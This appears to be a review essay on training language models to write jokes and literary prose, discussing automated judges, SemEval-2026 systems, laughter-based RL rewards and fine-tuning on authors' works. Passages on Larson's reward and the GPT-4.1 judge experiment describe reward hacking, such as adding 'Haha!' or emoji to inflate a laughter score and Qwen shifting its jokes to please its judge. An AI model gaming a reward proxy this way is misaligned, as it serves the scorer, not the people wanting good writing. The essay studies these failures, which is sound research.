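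A panel of several models would therefore share many mistakes, and adding more models would help much less than adding independent judges. Voting could still reduce mistakes caused by the order of the options. DeepSeek favoured the third card and Grok the last, and when the same ten cards appeared in a new order, models repeated their choice only 50% to 63% of the time. Averaging over several orders would remove some of this noise, but the models' preferences in jokes would still differ from people's.

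### The SemEval-2026 system

*Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) makes the clearest claim that judging is now harder than writing. SemEval is a series of shared tests for language software. In this one, systems had to write jokes that fitted a news headline or contained certain words, and people then compared the systems' jokes in pairs.

For each request, Tikhonov and Ivanov generated 50 candidates with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The models listed associations with the subject, expanded and refined the list, and then combined the associations into jokes. Another prompting method encouraged less probable answers. A program then removed jokes that broke the rules and kept one from each group of near-duplicates.

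To choose among the rest, Tikhonov and Ivanov built a judge from people's past choices between jokes:

1. A language model listed seven to ten differences between the two jokes in each pair.
2. A program grouped thousands of these differences into 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline.
3. For each pair, a language model decided which joke had more of each feature.
4. A regression learned how much weight each feature should have in predicting which joke people preferred.

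They tested this on jokes from Reddit, a set rated by paid assessors, and Humor Arena, their own collection of 2,543 comparisons between machine-written one-liners. The learned judge was right 83%, 64% and 77% of the time, respectively. When they simply asked a language model which joke was better, it was right only 41%, 32% and 37% of the time.

Those last figures are oddly low, since guessing would give 50%. If the model always made a choice, reversing its choices would have been right 59% to 68% of the time. Perhaps the count treated ties or unusable answers as mistakes. Either way, the plain judge is a poor baseline, and comparing the learned judge with it may exaggerate the learned judge's advantage.

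The learned judge was also less accurate on a new audience, predicting between 51% and 72% of choices correctly when it was trained on one collection and tested on another. Tikhonov and Ivanov faced this problem because they couldn't use feedback from the contest's own raters and relied on Humor Arena preferences instead. A judge trained on those preferences had predicted choices in the other two collections with 61% accuracy.

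The system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. Tikhonov and Ivanov argue that modern models easily produce many plausible jokes, and the main difficulty is finding the one the audience will like best.

The contest doesn't test this claim because it compared complete systems, so the win could have come from better writer models, the step-by-step prompts or the judge. The winning margin was also fairly small. The system's Elo rating was 1041 in English and 1081 in Chinese. If an average system had a rating of 1000, the winner would beat it in about 56% of English comparisons and 61% of Chinese ones.

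More importantly, a first place doesn't show how good the rejected jokes were. Suppose the judge picked the funnier joke in 61% of random pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.34 between its scores and how funny the jokes are. Under the bell-curve assumption, its choice from 50 jokes would be 0.76 standard deviations better than average, while a perfect judge's choice would be 2.25 better. The judge would miss two thirds of the possible gain, as the claim suggests. But if the 50 jokes were all about equally funny, a standard deviation would be a small difference, and even a perfect judge's choice would be only slightly funnier than the rest.

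Entering a random joke from each batch alongside the judge's choice would have shown how much the judge's selection helped. If people had also rated every joke in the batch, we could see how much funnier the best one was than the one the judge chose.

### Laughter as a reward

In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) tried to avoid asking a judge for an opinion by using as the reward the probability that another language model would respond with laughter. The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, held ten-turn conversations with a partner model about office tasks such as sorting a supply cupboard. On about half the turns, the partner teased it, joked, complained or pointed out something odd. This gave the trained model chances to be funny, but it was instructed only to reply naturally.

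An "audience" model then continued the conversation as the partner. If $L$ is the logarithm of the probability that its continuation began with laughter, the humour score for a reply was

$$\frac{\max(L + 18.4,\ 0)}{18.4}$$

A laughter probability of one in 100 million or less scored 0, and a probability of 100% scored 1. The full reward also gave credit for staying on topic and penalised repetition and unwanted formatting.

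Before relying on this score, Larson looked for ways to cheat it. Adding "Haha!" to a reply raised $L$ by 6.36 nats on average, which makes laughter nearly 600 times as probable. A laughing emoji raised it almost as much. Larson then deleted laughter from the copy of the reply that the audience model read.

Another problem was that the audience model was more likely to laugh if the partner had laughed earlier, whatever the trained model had written. GRPO compares several conversations that start from the same situation, so a conversation could earn a higher reward because the partner happened to laugh. Of everything Larson measured, the partner's laughter was the best single predictor of differences in humour score between these conversations. In a controlled test, a laugh from the partner raised the score on the following turns by 0.102.

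Larson then deleted laughter from both speakers' text, which removed the advantage of eight common expressions, including "lol" and "hahaha". Three emoji and the emoticon "xD" still raised $L$ by 4.4 to 5.6 nats, but the trained model hardly ever used them, so they don't explain the results. Larson found these weaknesses by searching for them, and the model had not learned to exploit all of them during training.

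Larson also tried to reward surprise directly. A language model predicted an ordinary reply and then one with a twist. The actual reply passed if its embedding differed from that of the ordinary prediction and was closer to that of the twist. Of 50 witty replies, 12 passed, compared with 13 of 50 replies whose words were in random order. Lange's CoVO reward, which rests on a similar idea, also rewarded text that wasn't funny.

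A fluency check perfectly separated the shuffled replies from the real ones. But when Larson combined it with the surprise test, it also rejected some of the witty replies, and the combination failed other checks. Larson used neither version in training. Witty writing is often slightly odd, so a filter strict enough to remove nonsense can also remove some of the jokes.

Each of the three training runs lasted 200 GRPO steps and started from the model that the previous run had produced. The humour score had 30% of the reward weight in RL-C and 60% in RL-D and RL-E. Only RL-E trained with laughter deleted from both speakers' text, and it also had more trainable parameters. Before training RL-E, Larson set a target gain of 0.015 in the humour score.

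| Run | Gain in combined score | Gain in humour score |
|---|---|---|
| RL-C | 0.0593 | little change |
| RL-D | 0.0257 | 0.0032 |
| RL-E | 0.0903 | 0.0092 |
| RL-E, second set of conversations | 0.0951 | 0.0148 |
| RL-E, third set of conversations | 0.1092 | 0.0086 |

All gains are measured against the original Qwen model. When Larson rescored the RL-D conversations with laughter deleted, the humour gain fell from 0.0032 to 0.0001. RL-E never reached the target but came very close in the second set.

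Most of RL-E's improvement had little to do with humour. In the main test of 1,000 conversations, the number that scored zero fell from 184 to 110. A single formatting fault, such as text between asterisks, could give a conversation a score of zero. By a rough calculation, avoiding zeros accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.09 gain in the combined score, and the higher humour score accounts for about 0.003.

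A humour gain of 0.0092 means that laughter became about 18% more likely, from a very low starting probability. Adding one "Haha!" would have raised the uncorrected score much more. The gain was also small compared with the noise in the scores. When Larson sent 200 scoring requests at once, repeated scores for the same text typically differed by 1.4 to 1.7 nats, while the training gain was about 0.17 nats. Averaging over 1,000 conversations makes a gain this small detectable, but GRPO has to learn from groups of eight.

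No human rated the conversations from before and after training, so it is unclear why the gain was small. Qwen may have produced few funnier replies to reinforce, or it may have produced enough of them but the audience model didn't reward them consistently.

Larson's attempt to replace the audience model suggests that a judge trained on one kind of humour may not work for others. A scorer trained on ratings from the *New Yorker* contest had learned to rank captions for new cartoons. On office conversations, its rankings tended to be the opposite of the audience model's for every kind of remark from the partner. When Larson reviewed pairs of replies and preferred one, that choice more often agreed with the audience model. The review reflected one person's taste, and where Larson had no preference, neither reply was funny.

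### GPT-4.1 as the judge

Larson cites an informal experiment from a 2025 blog post that shows more clearly how a judge's preferences come to dominate a model's writing. Qwen3-8B wrote jokes, GPT-4.1 scored them, and GRPO trained Qwen on the scores. When GPT-4.1 was given the simplest instruction, to rate each joke's funniness from 1 to 5, Qwen kept repeating classic jokes.

The experimenters then asked GPT-4.1 to score originality as well. The reward climbed steadily, and Qwen began writing absurd jokes with "bonus jokes" at the end. One of these brought in a tiny alien spaceship, and GPT-4.1 gave the joke 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality. The experimenters disagreed with GPT-4.1's scores and with its choice of the best joke.

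In another attempt, GPT-4.1 rated only humour but was told to consider originality. The reward rose again, this time through jokes about people cheated by the devil, including one about a timeshare in hell. For fun, the experimenters also rewarded Qwen for being as unfunny as possible. In one resulting joke, a dog is told that it is a terrible listener and replies that it isn't a dog person. The post's writer found this funnier than the jokes produced by rewarding humour.

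GPT-4.1's scores weren't a good guide to what the experimenters found funny. Better instructions might have helped. One reader reported that Claude 3.7 gave one of the winning jokes 6 out of 10, but only 3 when told to expect both good and bad jokes and to be completely honest. Another reader tried the same thing and still got a 7.

The rising reward shows that Qwen could change its writing to suit the judge. We can't conclude that it would have become funnier with a better judge, because an 8-billion-parameter model may not have written many good jokes for a better judge to reward. Someone would have had to read a large number of its jokes from before training to find out.

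### Letting experts search the samples

A direct test would compare the automatic judge with people who are good at recognising humour, by having both choose from the starting model's samples. The experimenters could draw 1,000 captions for each of 20 cartoons and remove exact duplicates. The experts and the judge would each pick the best caption from the first 10, then from the first 100, then from the full set.

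A separate group of readers would then compare these choices without knowing where they came from. The comparison would also include a random caption from the starting model, one from the model trained with reinforcement learning, and human captions from the middle and top of the contest. These readers must not include the experts, or the test would partly measure whether the experts like their own choices.

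| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The experts' choices improve with larger pools and clearly beat the judge's choices | The model writes better captions than the judge finds |
| The experts' choices stop improving while still well below good human captions | The model rarely or never writes anything better |
| One caption from the trained model is about as good as the experts' choice from 10 | Training saved roughly the work of an expert reading 10 samples |
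| One caption from the trained model beats the experts' choice from 1,000 | Training reached captions that the starting model almost never produces |

More than one of these could be true. A model might write much better captions than the ones its judge picks and still fall short of good human writers. Training might also improve the model's average caption without improving its best ones, so experts should also search a pool of the trained model's captions.

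The second row depends on the experts noticing a good caption, which is hard after reading hundreds of bad ones. The experimenters could check this by hiding a few highly rated but little-known human captions in each pool. If the experts picked out most of these but almost none of the model's captions, the limit would be in the model. If the automatic judge gave the hidden captions low scores, the limit would also be in the judge.

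By the same rough estimate as before, even the best expert's judgments in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* had a correlation of only about 0.5 with readers' taste. Averaging five such experts would raise this to about 0.8 if their mistakes were independent, but in that study the majority vote did no better than the best expert. Experts probably share some preferences that ordinary readers don't. It would be safer to have experts make a shortlist and a large group of readers vote on it.

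The work would be tedious but feasible. At five seconds per caption, one expert could read 1,000 captions for each of 20 cartoons in about 28 hours. A smaller version could start with existing jokes, because Tikhonov and Ivanov have published their candidates and the judge's rankings. People could rate the chosen joke, a random one and all the rejected ones for each of a few dozen requests. With only 50 candidates per request, this wouldn't reveal very rare jokes, but it would show whether the winning system rejected better jokes than it submitted.

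## Does a stronger model or new writing to learn from raise the limit?

A better judge can only choose from what the model writes. To get better candidates, developers can start from a stronger model or fine-tune the one they have on writing from elsewhere, such as a larger model's jokes or a novelist's books.

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning reweight the model's own samples, so a text has to turn up before either method can favour it. SFT has no such requirement, because somebody else supplies the text. For a single token with probability $p$ and score $z$, an SFT example raises the score in proportion to

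$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1-p$$

Reinforcement learning that gives this token a reward of 1 and every other token 0 raises the token's score in proportion to $p(1-p)$ on average, because the model first has to sample the token. If $p$ is 0.1%, SFT raises the score a thousand times as much. In an invented example, a joke that depends on three such words would turn up about once in a billion samples, so reinforcement learning would almost certainly never reward it. SFT would raise the scores of all three words at nearly full strength each time the joke appeared in its training examples.

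SFT doesn't score anything, though, so the model learns to imitate dull writing as readily as good writing. With enough examples, the model writes like its source, and the limit then depends on who wrote and chose the examples.

### Learning jokes from larger models

In *HumorGen*, Edward Ajayi and Prasenjit Mitra trained a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, to write jokes. They used two larger models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B, as its teachers.

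The teachers wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, which were news headlines or pairs of words. They wrote four jokes per prompt in each of six comic personas: an anxious overthinker, a cynic, an observer of everyday life, a punster, an optimist and an absurdist. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the jokes by comparing them in pairs. Ajayi and Mitra then fine-tuned the student on the top ten for each prompt, 12,000 jokes in all. The fine-tuning took about seven minutes.

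One headline reported that Denzel Washington no longer watches movies. In the top-ranked joke, he whispers plot spoilers to his Oscar until the statue begs for a projector. The punster's line, that even Washington is tired of seeing Denzel Washington on a screen, ranked second from last, though some people would reverse the two.

Ajayi and Mitra trained two more versions from the fine-tuned student. One used DPO on pairs of high-ranked and low-ranked jokes, and the other used an offline variant of GRPO on all 24. Llama then compared their jokes with other models' jokes on 50 headlines from the SemEval-2026 contest. On the rating scale in the table, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means about 91%.

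| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1379 |
| Kimi K2 (teacher) | 1280 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1248 |
| Student after SFT | 1140 |
| Student after SFT and DPO | 1135 |
| Student after SFT and offline GRPO | 1090 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1023 |
| Student before training | 673 |

By these ratings, the fine-tuned student's jokes would beat the untrained model's about 94% of the time. That is a very large gain for seven minutes of training, but it doesn't show that the student can now write jokes it couldn't write before. A judge that ranked jokes as Llama does could achieve the same win rate by picking the best of about 15 jokes from the untrained model. Ajayi and Mitra didn't test this.

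Llama both chose the training jokes and scored the results, so the student may partly have learned to write jokes that Llama scores highly. The fine-tuned student had a similar lead over the untrained one when a second model, Qwen 2.5 72B, judged them, but Qwen is from the same family as the student and one of the teachers.

In a small human check, three master's students in computer science or AI chose the funnier joke in 60 pairs, and Llama agreed with the majority on 35. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight. The three students all agreed only slightly more often than they would have by flipping coins. Only five of the pairs compared the fine-tuned student model with the untrained one, far too few to confirm the gain.

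Training on other people's writing can also make a model worse. When Ajayi and Mitra fine-tuned the student further on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian, its rating fell from 1084 to 653 in a separate comparison. They suggest that stage jokes depend on live delivery. Another possibility is that Llama prefers the machine-written style the student had learned first.

### Preference training on a fixed set of jokes

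The offline variant of GRPO turns each joke's advantage $A_i$ into a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{A_i}}{\sum_j e^{A_j}}$$

The student then imitates all 24 jokes, each according to its weight. Every weight is positive, so training makes even the last-place joke more likely, though by less than the others. Ordinary GRPO would make a below-average sample less likely.

This may explain why the method did worse than SFT alone. SFT used only the best ten jokes, and the offline method then trained the model on the other 14 as well. Ajayi and Mitra also tried flatter weights, with the best joke counting only about seven times as much as the worst. That version was rated 955, against 1094 for the original weights in the same comparison.

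They conclude that preference training adds little once the SFT examples are good. The experiment supports this only for training that reuses the same jokes. The student wrote no jokes of its own during DPO or offline GRPO, so it could not be rewarded for writing one better than its teachers' jokes. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether exploration would help. SFT had already used the best jokes in the pool, so the student could only learn how the jokes ranked.

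### Fine-tuning on an author's complete works

The best evidence that other people's writing can raise a model's level comes from literary prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared chatbots with 28 trained writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a master's degree in creative writing. (Chakrabarty also led the experiment on edited drafts.) The task was to write up to 450 words in the voice of an acclaimed author, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Annie Ernaux.

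The writers and the chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions for each of 50 authors, including 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each one, and trained the copy to turn the description back into the passage. They left out the original passages they had based the test on.

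The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often readers chose the machine's passage. The figures for prompted models are converted from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
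| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning changed the trained writers' verdict on quality, but general readers had preferred the machine's writing from the start. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined readers' reasons for their preferences. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while the trained writers looked at narrative voice, imagery and the inner life of the characters. So how much fine-tuning raised the limit depends on which readers are judging.

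The figures for fine-tuning are based on thousands of judgments but only 30 machine-written passages, one for each author. The prompted passages came from three models and covered 20 additional authors, so training wasn't the only difference between the two conditions. The instructions also supplied the content, so the models didn't have to invent it.

The study took one passage from each model for each comparison, so it can't show how good the best of many prompted samples would have been. There is a hint in the results from an automatic detector of machine writing, which flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. If about 3% of prompted passages pass the detector, 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one that does. On this measure, fine-tuning made common a kind of text that prompting already produced occasionally, though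 passing a detector is much easier than writing like Han Kang.

### Stronger models on the same prompts

Ajayi and Mitra (2026) also ran a wider comparison in *HumorRank*, giving nine models the same 300 SemEval headlines and 400 more varied prompts, such as odd facts and everyday complaints. Llama 3.3 70B was again the main judge.

| Model | Headlines | Varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1308 | 1315 |
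| Kimi K2 | 1157 | 1242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1115 | 1024 |
| *HumorGen* student after SFT | 1093 | 1098 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1038 | 1054 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 1015 | 1010 |
| Qwen3 32B | 977 | 943 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 761 | 792 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 537 | 524 |

A second judge ranked the models in nearly the same order. Llama put its own jokes second from last, so the ranking shows no obvious favouritism.

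The human ratings support Llama's judgements less than they appear to. Three people judged 90 pairs in which both jokes were meant to be funny. Ajayi and Mitra measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is normally 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.416 among the three people and 0.432 with Llama added. Coin flips would score about 0.44 if all nine models won equally often, because the calculation used the names of the winning models. Two people flipping coins would name the same winner for half of the pairs, while two winners taken from different pairs would match only about one time in nine, and alpha treats that gap as agreement beyond chance. On these closely matched pairs, people may have had no shared preference for Llama to match.

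Human votes on the SemEval contest itself show much smaller differences between systems. In *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) report that their baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a simple prompt, tied for first place in every part of the contest. Most of the elaborate systems scored at best slightly higher, within the margin of error. Tikhonov and Ivanov's winning English system took its jokes from stronger models such as GPT-5. Its rating had a 95% confidence interval of 1009 to 1064.

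So human voters didn't clearly prefer jokes from stronger models, even when a trained judge selected the jokes. The large gaps in *HumorRank* may partly reflect how consistent its judge was. These ratings measure how often one side wins, not by how much, so a language model with a fixed taste can produce a large gap from a small difference. Human voters who disagree with each other will produce a smaller gap.

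### What can we credit to pretraining?

Size alone doesn't explain the ranking in *HumorRank*. Its ratings imply that Qwen3 32B would beat Llama 3.3 70B, a model about twice its size, on about 78% of headlines. The two models also differ in pretraining data and later training, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

The *HumorGen* student is more informative because its pretraining stayed the same. Fine-tuning raised its rating on the headlines by 555 points, more than the 331-point gap between Qwen3 32B and GPT-5. Much of the difference in how a language model rates chatbots could therefore come from what developers do after pretraining.

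To see what pretraining contributes, we need to give different pretrained models the same later training. The experiments with Darling, which rewards variety as well as quality, come close. Llama 3.3 70B led Llama 3.1 8B on a creative-writing test by 101 points before Darling training and by 626 points after it. Although the two models had also had different instruction tuning, the larger one seems to have had more unused ability for the reward to bring out. If so, comparing ordinary chatbots one text at a time would underestimate the value of stronger pretraining.

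A newer model can also write worse than an older one. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the writing in GPT-5.2, then the company's latest model, "I think we just screwed that up." According to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026), users had complained that its prose was harder to read than earlier models', particularly GPT-4.5's, and Altman attributed this to a deliberate choice to put technical abilities first. This suggests that progress in other abilities won't automatically improve a model's prose, though his remark isn't a measurement and leaves unclear whether the fault lay in pretraining or in later training.

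### New ability, or old ability within reach?

When fine-tuning works, it may have taught the model something new. Or it may have led the model to write more often in ways it learned in pretraining but rarely used, perhaps because instruction tuning had narrowed its output.

The second explanation fits the literary experiment well. GPT-4o's pretraining data probably included many of the 30 authors' books, so the "new" writing may have been largely familiar. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on one author's books can make it reproduce passages by other authors that it memorised in pretraining, while fine-tuning on synthetic stories has little such effect. This is direct evidence that fine-tuning can make stored text reachable. But composing a new passage in an author's voice is a different skill, and fine-tuning may not make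 it reachable in the same way.

The amount of text didn't seem to matter either. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no relation between the size of an author's complete works and the improvement from fine-tuning, although the most expensive model cost about 11 times as much as the cheapest. If the models were learning to write from these books, longer training sets should have helped, unless even the smallest was already large enough.

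Part of the gain came from avoiding clichés, which doesn't require a new ability. Before fine-tuning, trained writers tended to dislike the passages that the detector rated as most machine-like, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it.

On the other hand, the prompted models had 20 excerpts by the author and still did badly with the trained writers. If the models already had the ability and only needed a cue, those excerpts might have been enough. But a chatbot's habits may be too strong for a prompt to override, and the experiment can't tell us whether the models lacked the ability or their habits kept them from using it.

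Seven minutes of fine-tuning in *HumorGen* can't have taught the student much about the world, but it may have taught the student to build jokes out of absurd comparisons. One of the teachers' jokes compares Denzel Washington to a GPS that no longer does directions. The student's joke about Brazil hosting a climate summit ends, "It's like asking an arsonist to sell insurance." The student must have learned about arson and insurance in pretraining. Two jokes aren't enough to tell how much of the gain came from learning to make such comparisons. But the student improved about as much on the varied prompts as on headlines, so what it learned wasn't specific to the news.

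If fine-tuning mainly brings out what pretraining taught, a modest set of well-chosen texts should be enough, and a stronger pretrained model should gain more from the same set. If it mainly adds ability, developers will need a large supply of excellent writing that the model hasn't seen. The *HumorGen* student's results are slight evidence for investing in a stronger pretrained model. The student learned from jokes that Llama had picked as the best of each batch, yet by Llama's own ratings it would lose to single attempts by Kimi K2 about 69% of the time. Its pretraining may have held it back, although nearly half of its examples came from its other teacher, which was slightly weaker than Kimi K2.
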